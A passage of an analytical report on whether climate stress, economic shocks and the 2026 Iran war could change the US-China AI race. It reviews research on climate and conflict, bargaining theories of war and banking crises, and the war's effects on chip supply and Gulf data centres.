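In the stable country, the same projection adds one outbreak about every 10,000 years. The countries that build frontier AI and make its chips resemble this country more closely, so climate is unlikely to affect the race by starting a civil war in one of them.

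These figures probably overstate the effect on new civil conflicts, because the averages include smaller kinds of violence. Buhaug and Nina von Uexkull reviewed the evidence for the European Union's Joint Research Centre in *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026). They found more consistent evidence that climate affects the course of existing conflicts than that it starts new ones. They also found that climate matters more for local clashes, such as fights between neighbouring communities, than for major wars. They have medium confidence in both findings.

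### Syria

Syria is the best-known example of a climate war. A record drought hit the region from 2007 to 2010, farming collapsed, and many families moved to the cities. Protests began in March 2011, and civil war followed. In 2015 Kelley and co-authors argued that climate change had made the drought worse and so had probably helped start the war.

Selby and co-authors tested each step of this story in 2017. They found no clear evidence that climate change had contributed to the drought. They also found that the drought had caused much less migration than others had alleged, and they found no solid evidence that the migrants had helped to start the war. Buhaug and von Uexkull doubt the story too, pointing out that the protests were about politics and were part of a wider awakening in the region. Neighbouring countries also suffered extreme weather, and Buhaug and von Uexkull think Syria differed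 because its government's ruthless response turned a peaceful uprising into a war.

The drought may still have played some part. In their literature review *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, Xie, Hao and colleagues credit Selby with helping to debunk the strongest claims, but they cite later studies in which low rainfall was one cause, though presumably less important than others.

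Hsiang and Burke (2025), in *Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change*, estimate how large that part might have been. They start from Kelley's finding that winter rainfall was on average 2.48 standard deviations below normal, and that climate change was responsible for 1.08 of these. From the 2015 review they take an average increase in conflict risk of 3.54 percent for each standard deviation of lasting drought. The part due to climate change therefore raised Syria's risk by

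1.08 × 3.54 = 3.8 percent,

and the natural part of the drought raised it by another 4.9 percent. Once they allow for uncertainty in both inputs, their main estimate for climate change is 3.6 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 7.3. If Syria's risk of conflict without the drought had been 10 percent, the whole drought would have raised it to about 10.9 percent, and climate change would account for less than half a percentage point.

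The calculation assumes that Syria reacted to drought as an average country would. It relies on Kelley's account of the drought, which Selby disputes, and on effect sizes from 2015 that are probably too high. But it leaves out the unusual heat of those years, which may have mattered more than the lack of rain. Hsiang and Burke conclude that climate change was unlikely to be responsible for most of the risk.

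Their result can be reconciled with Selby's, because an effect of 4 percent could be real even if it didn't show up in the protesters' demands. Hsiang and Burke estimate how much the drought raised the risk of war, and we can't determine from that whether this war would have happened without the drought.

### El Niño and drought

El Niño gives researchers a large natural experiment. Every few years the surface of the tropical Pacific warms, bringing drought to some regions and heavy rain to others, and politics does not influence the timing. In 2011 Hsiang and co-authors linked this cycle to conflict, and other researchers heavily contested the finding.

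A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 examined armed conflict from 1950 to 2023. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that the risk of conflict was generally higher during El Niño than during La Niña, the opposite phase of the cycle. The link appeared mainly where El Niño brings drought, as in Central America and southern Africa. The risk increased only after drought conditions passed a threshold, rather than rising steadily with their severity.

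The threshold would help explain why average effects are small, since the averages would combine a few severe droughts with many mild ones that had no effect. But the pattern differed between large regions and small local areas. Until someone can explain why, an exact tipping point deserves little weight.

*Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) reduces selective reporting by running the analysis for all 1,344 combinations of eight world regions, three types of conflict, four map scales and 14 time frames, although some combinations contained too few conflicts to analyze. The data run from 1991 to 2015, and a drought means conditions at least one standard deviation drier than normal for the place and season.

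Drought's effect on conflict did vary by place, especially its effect on how many people died in the fighting. Michelini tested 66 social, political and geographic conditions that might explain why, such as population, infant mortality and democracy. Many mattered in some versions of the analysis but not others. The only one that held up broadly was a combined estimate of how likely a place was to have conflict without a drought, and even this was significant in just 17.7 percent of versions.

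This supports the common description of climate as a "threat multiplier", which makes existing dangers worse instead of creating new ones, but the multiplier is small. In the typical estimate, each extra percentage point of existing risk made the effect of drought on conflict deaths 0.25 percent larger, so 30 extra points would make it about 7.5 percent larger. At least a quarter of the estimates were in the opposite direction, and Michelini concludes that drought plays only a small part in armed conflict overall.

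The conflict data may understate drought's effect on conflict. They leave out clashes in which nobody dies and tend to miss events in the countryside, where drought would be most likely to cause conflict between herders and farmers. But they are good enough to cast doubt on claims that drought drives large wars.

### Climate against other causes

The effect is also small compared with those of other causes. In a 2019 assessment, Mach and co-authors interviewed experts for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days of discussion. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but they thought that poverty, weak states and inequality between groups mattered more. The assessment carries extra weight because Burke and Buhaug, who had taken opposite sides in the earlier dispute, both co-wrote it.

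Justin Mankin, who co-wrote the El Niño study, told Inside Climate News that social, political and economic conditions influence conflict far more than climate does. Climate, he said, affects when and where existing weaknesses turn into violence.

According to Koubi, the 2022 report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found no direct link between climate change and conflict but emphasized indirect links through economies and politics. However, it singled out drought as a particular concern for conflict within countries as warming continues.

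The Joint Research Centre brief concludes with high confidence, on the IPCC's scale, that poverty, dependence on farming, bad government and a history of violence have so far affected conflict more than climate variability has. The world had 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most on record, and temperatures have also reached new highs, but this doesn't show that warming caused the increase in conflict. The other causes are strong enough to explain most of the increase.

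The past may become a poorer guide to how climate affects conflict. If warming brings droughts worse than any in the data, societies that have always coped could reach their limits, and the average effects found in today's studies would be too low. Buhaug and von Uexkull mention this possibility but have low confidence in it, and equally low confidence that climate change will lead to more wars between states.

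### How a failed harvest could lead to fighting

Much of the research on the causes of conflict concerns income. A farmer whose crop has failed has less to lose by joining a rebellion and may accept a rebel leader's pay. Lost income can also deepen resentment between groups, and it reduces the tax revenue a government needs to pay police or help the hungry.

A study of piracy by Jiang and LaFree, which Koubi cites, offers some support for the importance of income. When the ocean warms off East Africa, fish become scarcer and piracy increases. In the South China Sea, warmer water brings more fish, and piracy decreases. If heat simply made people aggressive, piracy should have increased in both places.

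Proving that income links environmental stress to civil war is harder, because wars also reduce income. In 2004 Miguel and co-authors addressed this problem by using rainfall, which affects farm incomes but is not affected by war. They found that low rainfall reduced growth and raised the risk of conflict. But rainfall might also lead to conflict in other ways, such as through migration, in which case the method overstates the role of income. Later studies using similar methods have had mixed results.

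Competition for land and water is another possible cause of conflict. Eberle and co-authors found that a 1°C rise in temperature made conflict 54 percent more likely in parts of Africa where farmers and herders live side by side, compared with 17 percent elsewhere. This difference suggests that an average for the whole continent is a poor guide to the risk in a particular area.

Scarcity doesn't always lead to violence, which sometimes increases when resources are abundant. Xie and colleagues describe cattle raiders who prefer wet seasons because thick vegetation hides them and rain washes away their tracks. Rebels can also feed themselves more easily when the land is productive. A disaster that hurts rebels tends to reduce fighting for a while, but one that weakens the government can increase it.

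The evidence is weakest for migration, which is central to much of Ren's case. Climate clearly makes people move, but Buhaug and von Uexkull find limited evidence that this leads to conflict, except among herders in regions such as the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Koubi reports that urban migrants who have lived through both sudden disasters and long-term climate stress are more likely to join protests for migrants' rights. Such protests are very different from the refugee crises that Ren expected to make the United States and China trust each other less.

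### What weakens the link

If lost income is an important cause of the violence, replacing it should reduce the violence. Burke and colleagues describe three studies that test this by comparing places before and after a welfare programme reached them. In India, a guarantee of paid work for rural households weakened the link between poor monsoons and a long-running Maoist rebellion. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the link between heat and murder, though the payments no longer had this effect after five years. In Indonesia, a similar programme weakened the link between rainfall and suicide.

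Burke and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence for any policy. But only the Indian study concerns group conflict, and the Mexican result suggests that a successful programme may not work for long.

Irrigation can also protect income, because a farmer with a reliable canal depends less on the next rainfall. In Indonesia, the link between rainfall and violence was much weaker in irrigated areas. Hardier crops may also weaken this link. In a study of China between 1470 and 1900, droughts caused fewer peasant revolts than before after farmers adopted the sweet potato, which survives dry weather.

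Political power also seems to affect whether environmental stress leads to conflict. In Africa, conflict is especially likely when a politically weak ethnic group gets less rain than a more powerful neighbour. Lack of rain also pushes herders in the Sahel onto farmland, but this leads to less fighting in countries where herders are better represented in the national government. In a laboratory experiment in Nairobi, researchers paid people to play a game in which they could destroy other players' winnings. Members of politically disadvantaged groups destroyed more when the room was hot. Burke and colleagues admit that behaviour in a game is only indirect evidence about real violence.

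In Michelini's results, most conditions that looked important in a single study looked less important across many versions of the analysis, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these protections. The evidence for the Indian work programme is stronger than most, because the researcher could compare places before and after it arrived. If existing conflict risk matters most, conflict prevention should also limit the harm from drought, even when nobody designs it with the climate in mind.

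War can destroy these protections. It ruins irrigation, cuts tax revenue and leaves people less willing to cooperate, so a country that has just fought a war is more exposed to the next drought. A debt crisis could have a similar effect if it forced a government to cut welfare payments shortly before a harvest failed.

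## Whether stress makes major powers more hostile or their institutions weaker

Most of the evidence on climate and conflict concerns violence inside poor countries that depend on farming. The expert assessment that Mach led in 2019 was also about conflict within countries. According to Stanford University's *Does climate change cause armed conflict?*, the experts estimated a 26 percent chance that four degrees of warming would substantially increase the risk of such conflict. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences warns that existing studies cover particular places over short periods and offer little guidance on long-term global dynamics.

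Frontier AI comes mainly from the United States and China, where a bad harvest is very unlikely to start a rebellion. A shock could still change their race by making the two governments more hostile to each other, which would raise enmity in the race model, or by leaving them less able to make and enforce rules. Researchers have studied both effects, but they have fewer cases and agree less about the results than they do for rebellions.

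### Why a costly war needs explaining

Wars destroy things that both sides want. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides would therefore have done better to agree on the outcome in advance, without fighting. To explain a war, we have to show what stopped them from making that deal.

Suppose two countries share a river that carries 100 units of water a year. Country A has a 60% chance of winning a war for all of the water, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 units to A and 40 − 10 = 30 units to B, so both would prefer any treaty that gives A between 50 and 70 units and B the rest.

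Now a drought cuts the river to 60 units. War is worth 36 − 10 = 26 units to A and 24 − 10 = 14 to B, so any treaty that gives A between 26 and 46 units still beats fighting for both sides. If water becomes so valuable that the same war costs each side the equivalent of only 5 units, the range narrows to between 31 and 41 units, but a treaty within it still beats fighting. Chris Blattman's doubts about water wars rest on this reasoning.

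Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might miss the deal. The first is that each government knows more than its rival about its own weapons and willingness to fight, and has a reason to exaggerate both, so its rival may dismiss a serious threat as a bluff. The second is that no court enforces treaties between states, so a government cannot rely on a promise that its rival will later gain by breaking. Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually offer each other something else in return.

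Broken promises matter most when power is shifting. Suppose the river will carry 100 units a year for ten years. A war would settle who owns it for good, but each side would lose 100 units by fighting, whoever wins. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will fall to 0.3 next year because B is arming. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 units to A. If A waits, it can get at most this year's 100 units plus whatever B would later give up to avoid a war. With 900 units left next year, B could expect 0.7 × 900 − 100 = 530 from fighting, so it would leave A no more than 370. A therefore attacks now, because waiting is worth at most 470 units.

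Both countries would have preferred a ten-year treaty that gave A 600 units and B 400. But A knew that B would break it once B was stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war, including preventive wars like this one. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI is in a similar position to A.

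On this account, how a shock is distributed matters more than its size. A shock that hurts two rivals equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged and gives both better uses for their money. A shock that hurts only one shifts power between them, and either may then doubt the other's promises.

Fearon accepts that fear can drive arms races, as the security dilemma holds, but he says this doesn't explain why two frightened governments can't bargain. His model leaves out irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their citizens suffer the harm. He thinks the second kind is very important in practice.

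### Disputes over rivers, fish and territory

Egypt gets 90 percent of its fresh water from the Nile and fears that a large Ethiopian dam will leave it short during droughts. India and Pakistan have similar tensions over the Indus. Even so, Koubi reports that countries have often shared rivers peacefully, and many have signed agreements to do so.

Colleen Devlin and Cullen Hendrix studied how rainfall affects militarised disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force short of war. *Look to Variability, Not Just Scarcity, for Water Conflict Clues* (Hendrix, 2014) reports that disputes were more common between countries whose rainfall varied a lot, but less likely when both countries had less rain than usual in the same year. The full study, *Trends and Triggers Redux*, also links disputes to low average rainfall, so a permanently dry climate may be more dangerous than a passing drought.

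Hendrix explains these results in terms of bargaining. Variable rainfall makes it hard to write a treaty that suits both wet and dry years. A shared drought reduces both governments' revenue and gives them more urgent things to spend it on. In 2012, for example, the United States budgeted $18.8 billion for farm relief, more than half of its disaster relief for the year. These results count against the simplest version of the pessimists' argument, that a worldwide harvest failure makes governments more aggressive towards each other.

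Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell (2021) reach a more worrying result in *Climate bones of contention*. They studied disputes over territory, rivers and the sea in Europe and the Western Hemisphere from 1901 to 2001. Unusual or volatile weather made new diplomatic disputes more likely and made states more likely to use or threaten force in existing ones. Their sample is more relevant to the AI powers than most because it includes the United States and many other rich countries, but it leaves out Asia. The United States and China share no river or land border. Their most dangerous disagreements, over Taiwan and the South China Sea, do concern territory and the sea, but unusual weather has no obvious bearing on either.

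Other studies find little or no effect. Phillip Stalley (2003) found that soil degradation and dense population raised the risk of militarised disputes, but that water scarcity had no effect. Gartzke (2012), in *Could climate change precipitate peace?*, found that countries have fought each other less as the planet has warmed. He doesn't attribute this to warming, because economic development increases fossil fuel use and may also make countries more peaceful.

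*Winter is Coming* (Iyigun, Nunn and Qian, 2017) links cooling between 1400 and 1900 to more conflict in Europe, North Africa and the Near East, which included leading powers of the day. But those were farming societies, in which a cold decade could ruin the economy and the treasury, whereas a modern power can import grain.

Warming might also create new things to fight over. Koubi notes that melting ice is exposing resources in the Arctic, where countries such as Russia and Norway have strong reasons to press their claims. The way governments describe the problem may also make them more hostile. Mankin told Inside Climate News that treating climate impacts as a security problem "invites militarized responses" to what are really problems of development and government.

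### When a rising power slows down

A long economic slump may be more dangerous than a drought. *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley, 2023) argues that the most dangerous states of the past 150 years were rising powers whose growth had slowed. Rapid growth gave them strong armies, raised their citizens' expectations and alarmed their rivals. When growth slowed, their leaders believed they had little time left to secure markets and resources abroad.

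Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, had set out the definition in an earlier paper. A great power qualifies if its economy grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade and its average growth then fell by at least half over the next. Nearly a dozen cases fit, according to Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, and these are the main ones:

| Power and period | What it did |
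|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Raised tariffs, built a large navy, fought Spain and took the Philippines and Puerto Rico |
| Russia, around 1900 | Occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops |
| Germany and Japan, between the world wars | Turned to authoritarian rule and conquest |
| France, from the 1970s | Sent 14,000 troops to former African colonies and intervened about a dozen times |
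| Japan, from the 1970s | Multiplied foreign investment by five, lent heavily to its companies and patrolled distant sea lanes |
| Russia, after 2008 | Pressed its neighbours to join a trade bloc and annexed Crimea |

Among these cases, a state was more likely to use force if foreign markets were closing to it, and if its government and major companies were closely tied. Beckley (2023), in *The Dangers of Peak China*, sees both conditions in China, whose growth rate fell by more than half during the 2010s. He argues that China responded by adopting industrial policies aimed at self-reliance, rapidly building warships and ramming more ships in disputed waters.

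Beckley told Tufts Now (2026) that slowing powers "pump more money into strategic industries and the military". If he is right, a Chinese slump could increase state spending on chips and AI and make Beijing more hostile.

But the record supports the theory less than it first appears to. Beckley defines expansion so broadly that almost any active foreign policy fits, counting both Japan's purchases of foreign companies in the 1970s and its conquests in the 1930s. He also selects powers that slowed down, so we can't tell whether they were more aggressive than powers that kept growing. He himself told Tufts Now that the era of rising powers led to two world wars and the Cold War.

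Slow growth may also matter less than the fear of falling behind rivals. In a book with Hal Brands, Beckley compares China with Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. According to Responsible Statecraft (2022), Germany was losing ground demographically and Japan strategically. Both expected to become weaker relative to their enemies, like country A in the river example. A recession that weakened China and the United States equally would not create that fear.

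It is also uncertain whether China has peaked. China Leadership Monitor quotes Beckley and Brands's projection that the country will lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million senior citizens between 2020 and 2035. AI could replace some of the missing workers, which would give Beijing a reason to invest in AI whether or not it felt threatened. Beckley's earlier paper also emphasised China's small share of high-technology markets, but Chinese AI laboratories have since stayed within months of the frontier.

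Trade is another difference from Beckley's historical cases. The United States and China depend on each other economically, so they can hurt each other through commerce instead of weapons, according to a commentary from Tufts University. Commercial retaliation alone would harm AI development if it cut off chips or the minerals needed to make them.

Beckley is less certain than his titles suggest. He told Tufts Now that a world without rising powers "could go either way", since older populations with strained public finances seem less willing to support wars abroad. His advice could still increase hostility. He wants the United States to act quickly to stop China from monopolising vital goods such as computer chips, but he warns that mishandling this policy could provoke China without deterring it.

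### Picking a quarrel to distract the public

A simpler theory, called diversionary war, is that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad to win support. Researchers have tested it for decades. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (2023) cites a 2008 review by Matthew Baum and Philip Potter that found little consistent evidence for it across countries.

China's record also gives little support to the idea that leaders start conflicts to distract from problems at home. Fravel (2023) argues in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion, partly because they have other ways to control public opinion. After the growth slump and the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the government used violence against its own citizens but made peace abroad, restoring relations with Indonesia, Singapore, Vietnam and South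 Korea by 1992.

M. Taylor Fravel sees a danger in a weak Chinese economy because leaders who feel vulnerable may react more sharply to outside challenges, to deter anyone from taking advantage. If so, American chip controls would be more likely to provoke retaliation during a Chinese slump than during a boom.

Better evidence links stress to disputes that stop well short of war. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* describes a dataset of more than 3,000 interactions between the United States and China from 1990 to 2010, in which China was twice as likely to start a dispute after the Shanghai stock market fell by 5 to 15 percent. Falls of that size happened in about three months of every year. Few households owned shares then, but many senior officials did. The proposed explanation is that a leader whose colleagues have lost money stirs up nationalism so that they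 won't dare to remove him.

These disputes faded quickly. In the month after such an episode, China's diplomacy with the United States, nearly all of it private, increased fourfold. During the first half of 2010, when Shanghai shares lost a third of their value, the American ambassador predicted that China would "stomp around and carry a small stick". Once the market settled in July, China accepted an invitation for its president to visit Washington and resumed military exchanges.

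The data end before Xi Jinping came to power, so the relationship may not hold under him. If it does, a crash in Chinese shares could bring a few months of public hostility while officials kept talking in private. The AI safety channel might survive that, provided US officials didn't mistake the public hostility for a change of policy.

### Whether a shared disaster calms great powers

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in April 2020 that pandemics make war between great powers less likely. States usually start wars because they expect to win. A pandemic makes soldiers ill, empties treasuries and leaves every government pessimistic about its own forces. Posen thought Covid-19 was weakening the major powers roughly equally, so none would see an opportunity to attack.

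This fits both the bargaining account and Devlin and Hendrix's finding about shared droughts. Within weeks, however, in June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died. The clash didn't lead to war, so it doesn't refute Posen, but it shows that a pandemic won't necessarily prevent a confrontation. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before the pandemic was over, though vaccines were widely available by then and Moscow was plainly not pessimistic enough to be deterred.

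Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, has argued that big shocks change world politics less than people expect. His 2014 book *The System Worked* argues that international institutions responded well to the 2008 financial crisis and prevented a return to the trade wars of the 1930s. In 2020 he predicted that Covid-19 would have few lasting effects, because it was barely changing the distribution of power or what states wanted.

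Beckley reads the years after 2008 differently, pointing to thousands of new trade and investment barriers that the largest economies put up against China. The two accounts partly cover different periods, since the barriers accumulated over a decade and multiplied after 2017. International institutions may survive a crisis that changes who governs their member countries, and those new governments may abandon the institutions later.

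### Voters after a banking crisis

Elections provide firmer evidence than theories about great powers because there are many more cases to study. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 and the dates of 103 systemic banking crises. It compares politics in the five years after a crisis with other years in the same country. Its data on extremist parties begin in 1919 because earlier sources don't allow a clean classification.

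On average, far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote before a crisis and about 10 percent afterwards. When the three economists allowed for growth and inflation and measured the change from the start of the recession, the gain was about 30 percent of the far right's previous share. That would raise a party from 6 percent to 7.8 percent, so the raw averages probably make the effect look too large. The result holds without the Great Depression or the 2008 crisis.

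Governments also became weaker, especially in recent decades:

| Elections since 1950 | Change in the five years after a crisis |
|---|---|
| Far-right vote share | Up 3.8 percentage points |
| Far-left vote share | No clear change |
| Governing parties' vote share | Down 4.4 percentage points |
| Opposition vote share | Up 3.5 percentage points |
| Number of parties in parliament | Up by 1.1 |

In the full sample from 1919, the average number of strikes, riots and demonstrations a year more than doubled, from about 1.2 to nearly three. Most of the political effects had faded after ten years. The aftermath of 2008 may be lasting longer, since the same economists titled a later article *The Financial Crisis Is Still Empowering Far-Right Populists*.

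Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and even very deep slumps without a banking crisis were much less disruptive. The study leaves out stock market crashes and currency crises that didn't bring down banks. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 would therefore not count as a crisis in the study, unless losses on loans to data centres spread to the banks.

A stronger far right could affect AI policy in opposite ways. Nationalist parties may want to beat China at any cost, or they may distrust technology companies and want to restrain them. Funke and colleagues measured neither attitude. The loss of government majorities seems easier to interpret, since any law, including one on AI, will be harder to pass in a divided parliament.

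Hostility between states can also weaken their governments at home, if fear leads them to spend more on arms. The *World Economic Outlook* (2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examines large increases in defence spending. Typically, spending rises by 2.7 percent of national income in two and a half years, with about two-thirds of the increase financed by deficits, and public debt rises by about 7 percent of national income within three years. In wartime, debt rises by about 14 percent and social spending falls. The IMF warns that such cuts could lead to unrest.

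### Bad weather and changes of regime

Weather shocks can bring down governments in poor countries, but they don't consistently favour democracy or dictatorship. In 2011, Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that countries in sub-Saharan Africa tended to become more democratic after low rainfall. They estimated that a temporary 1 percent fall in income raised the probability of a democratic transition by 1.3 percentage points. They argue that people have less to lose by revolting when their incomes fall, so rulers offer reforms to keep the peace.

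Storms seem to have the opposite effect on small islands. Muhammad Habibur Rahman and co-authors reported in 2022 that island states became more autocratic after severe storms. A government that controls emergency aid can use it to buy support while suppressing critics.

In a 2012 study, Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that a year that was 1°C hotter raised the chance of an irregular change of leader, such as a coup, by 3.9 percentage points in poor countries. This effect is large, but it depends on weather strongly affecting national income. There is little reason to expect it in the United States and China, where farming is a small part of the economy.

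### Which findings could apply to Washington and Beijing

Funke and colleagues include the United States in their sample, so their results are the best evidence on how a crisis might change its politics, but they fit the country imperfectly. The study counts elections to the House of Representatives but not presidential ones. Also, in a two-party system, a radical movement is more likely to take over an existing party than to found a new one, and the votes for that party might hardly change even if its policies changed a great deal.

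Slow growth could damage American institutions even without a banking crisis. Beckley thinks slow growth partly explains the country's polarisation, because people fight harder over existing wealth when they can't all become richer. He also told Tufts Now that the United States struggles to turn its wealth into usable power or mobilise resources for national goals. This difficulty would make a government-led AI programme harder to organise in a crisis, though companies could continue their work without one.

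China has no competitive national elections, so we can learn little about it from studies of voters. The Brookings evidence is about China itself and covers effects that appear within months, so it is relevant even to a three-year race. Beckley's theory is about what happens over a decade. It may help explain China's behaviour since 2010, but we can't use it to predict how Beijing would respond to a sudden recession in 2027.

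The 2026 energy shock may be the lopsided kind that the bargaining account treats as most dangerous, because China depends heavily on imported oil. A lasting shortage could convince its leaders that their position was deteriorating. But the shock evidently did not make Xi and Trump too hostile to negotiate. About seven months after the Gulf war began, Xi agreed to set up the AI safety channel with Trump, and two months later they met in Shenzhen.

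## Whether economic shocks cut or redirect AI investment

Despite the energy shock of 2026, American technology companies spent even more on data centres than they had planned before it began. This weakens the case that an economic shock would slow AI by cutting off its funding. But AI investment was already growing very fast when the war started, so rising spending doesn't prove that the war had no effect. The clearest damage was to the Gulf's hopes of hosting data centres, after Iran attacked several in the region.

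### The course of the war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and by 3 March one of its naval commanders was claiming full control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and in peacetime it carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) shows that Gulf oil output was 13.8 million barrels a day lower in March to May than in January and February.

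The United States and Iran agreed on a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but the United States then blockaded Iranian ports. In June an interim deal lifted the blockade and called for the Strait of Hormuz to reopen fully. A week later an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship. Iran had warned ships not to use a route that the US military oversaw, according to *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (Krauss, 2026). The United States struck Iran the day after the drone attack, Iran retaliated against Gulf states, and by mid-July the deal had collapsed. *US, Iran ceasefire unravels* (Gambrell, 2026) reports that the United States then restored its blockade and that Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to halt all energy exports from the region. On 11 August, *Strait of Hormuz traffic drops to seven ships* (Gnana, 2026) reported that ship owners were staying away as hopes of a new deal faded.

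Oil exports still recovered almost to normal in October, and in November they averaged about 13 million barrels a day, some 80 percent of the pre-war level. Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) describes tankers crossing the strait at night under American protection, their location systems and mobile phones switched off. Pipelines that avoid the strait carry about a third of the oil. Exporting oil this way is expensive and dangerous, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $96.30 a barrel on 2 December, after five tankers had reportedly struck mines in two days. Analysts at the bank ING still expected an oil surplus in 2027, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026).

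### Chip plants and the price of power

In April, when the strait was still mostly shut, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined how a closure lasting many more months would affect the supply of compute. It predicted that the war would have little effect on the AI industry unless it escalated dramatically.

Power stations rarely burn oil, so natural gas is the fuel that matters most for AI. The closure cut off about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled for transport by ship. By April, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the chips and memory for AI, get 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas.

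Chip plants use a lot of electricity, but their products are so valuable that the bill hardly matters. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, that would have cost about $3 billion, slightly more than 3 percent of TSMC's revenue of about $90 billion that year. Epoch AI puts the share at under 3 percent.

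Suppose half of the $90 billion was operating profit, roughly the margin Epoch AI gives. The table shows what would happen if electricity became more expensive while TSMC used the same amount and kept its own prices fixed.

| Electricity price | TSMC's yearly bill | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | $3 billion | $45 billion |
| Up 70% | $5.1 billion | $42.9 billion |
| Doubled | $6 billion | $42 billion |
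| Four times higher | $12 billion | $36 billion |
| Ten times higher | $30 billion | $18 billion |
| 16 times higher | $48 billion | None |

TSMC would also pass some of the cost on to Nvidia, which could easily pay it. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a processor for $40,000 and pays its suppliers about $10,000. If electricity makes up 3 percent of the suppliers' price, doubling the price of electricity would add about $300 to the cost of each processor.

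A shortage would be more dangerous than a high price, because in a blackout a chip plant can't get power by offering more money. If Taiwan lost a third of its gas and couldn't replace it, the country would be short of 10 to 13 percent of its electricity, which is more than TSMC uses, and the government would have to decide who went without. Epoch AI expects chip plants to be the last industrial customers to lose power. It also thinks the United States might supply Taiwan with gas, because the United States needs the chips too. Taiwan's government said a "major" gas producer had already promised it supplies.

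It doesn't seem to have needed such extreme measures. By July, Asian LNG prices were about 50 percent higher than when the war began, a smaller rise than in April. Technology companies also later bought servers in record amounts, which they could hardly have done if the chip plants had stopped.

### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and keep unwanted gases away from them. Before the war, about a third of the world's supply came from the Gulf, mostly Qatar. South Korea got 55 percent of its helium from the region and Taiwan 69 percent, according to *AI & Data Centers* (2026) by the consultancy The Asia Group. When the war began, spot prices rose by 40 to 100 percent almost immediately.

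The world still had enough helium to make chips. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, the semiconductor industry uses 24 percent of the world's helium. Losing a third of the supply left 67 percent, nearly three times what the industry needed. Chipmakers compete for it with hospitals, which use it in their scanners, and with other customers, but few of these can pay as much as the makers of AI chips. The difficulty was getting the helium to the right factories in time. South Korea had enough in reserve to last through June, and its memory makers looked for more in the United States.

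By late June, The Asia Group thought fears of a helium shortage were overstated, at least in the near term. It was more worried about small chip plants in Malaysia and Vietnam, which have thinner margins and smaller reserves. So a shortage would probably hurt makers of ordinary chips before it hurt Nvidia's suppliers. That could still cause trouble for AI, because data centres also need many cheap components.

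### Data centres outside the Gulf

An existing data centre will usually keep running when power becomes expensive. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an Nvidia H100 processor uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, while its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000. Even if electricity cost four times as much, the owner would lose money by switching it off.

Planned data centres are more vulnerable, because their builders haven't paid for the processors and can still cancel. Epoch AI thought that an energy crunch that raised total costs by 10 to 20 percent could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, especially those of smaller cloud companies with weak finances. But a company that gives up on a site in Germany may build in Texas instead, if it can find land and a grid connection there.

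The gas shock had little effect on the United States. Its export terminals were already working at full capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't draw more gas away from American power stations. Between the start of the war and July, gas prices rose by about 10 percent in the United States, while LNG prices rose by 25 percent in Europe. Mainland China was also well protected, because it gets only 3 percent of its electricity from gas. The two countries at the front of the AI race were less exposed to the gas shortage than most of their competitors, and there is little reason to think it changed the American lead.

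### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

The war most visibly damaged AI infrastructure in the Gulf. Iranian drones attacked American data centres there the day after the first strikes on Iran. More than six months later, Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story on MSN. Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed the company's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

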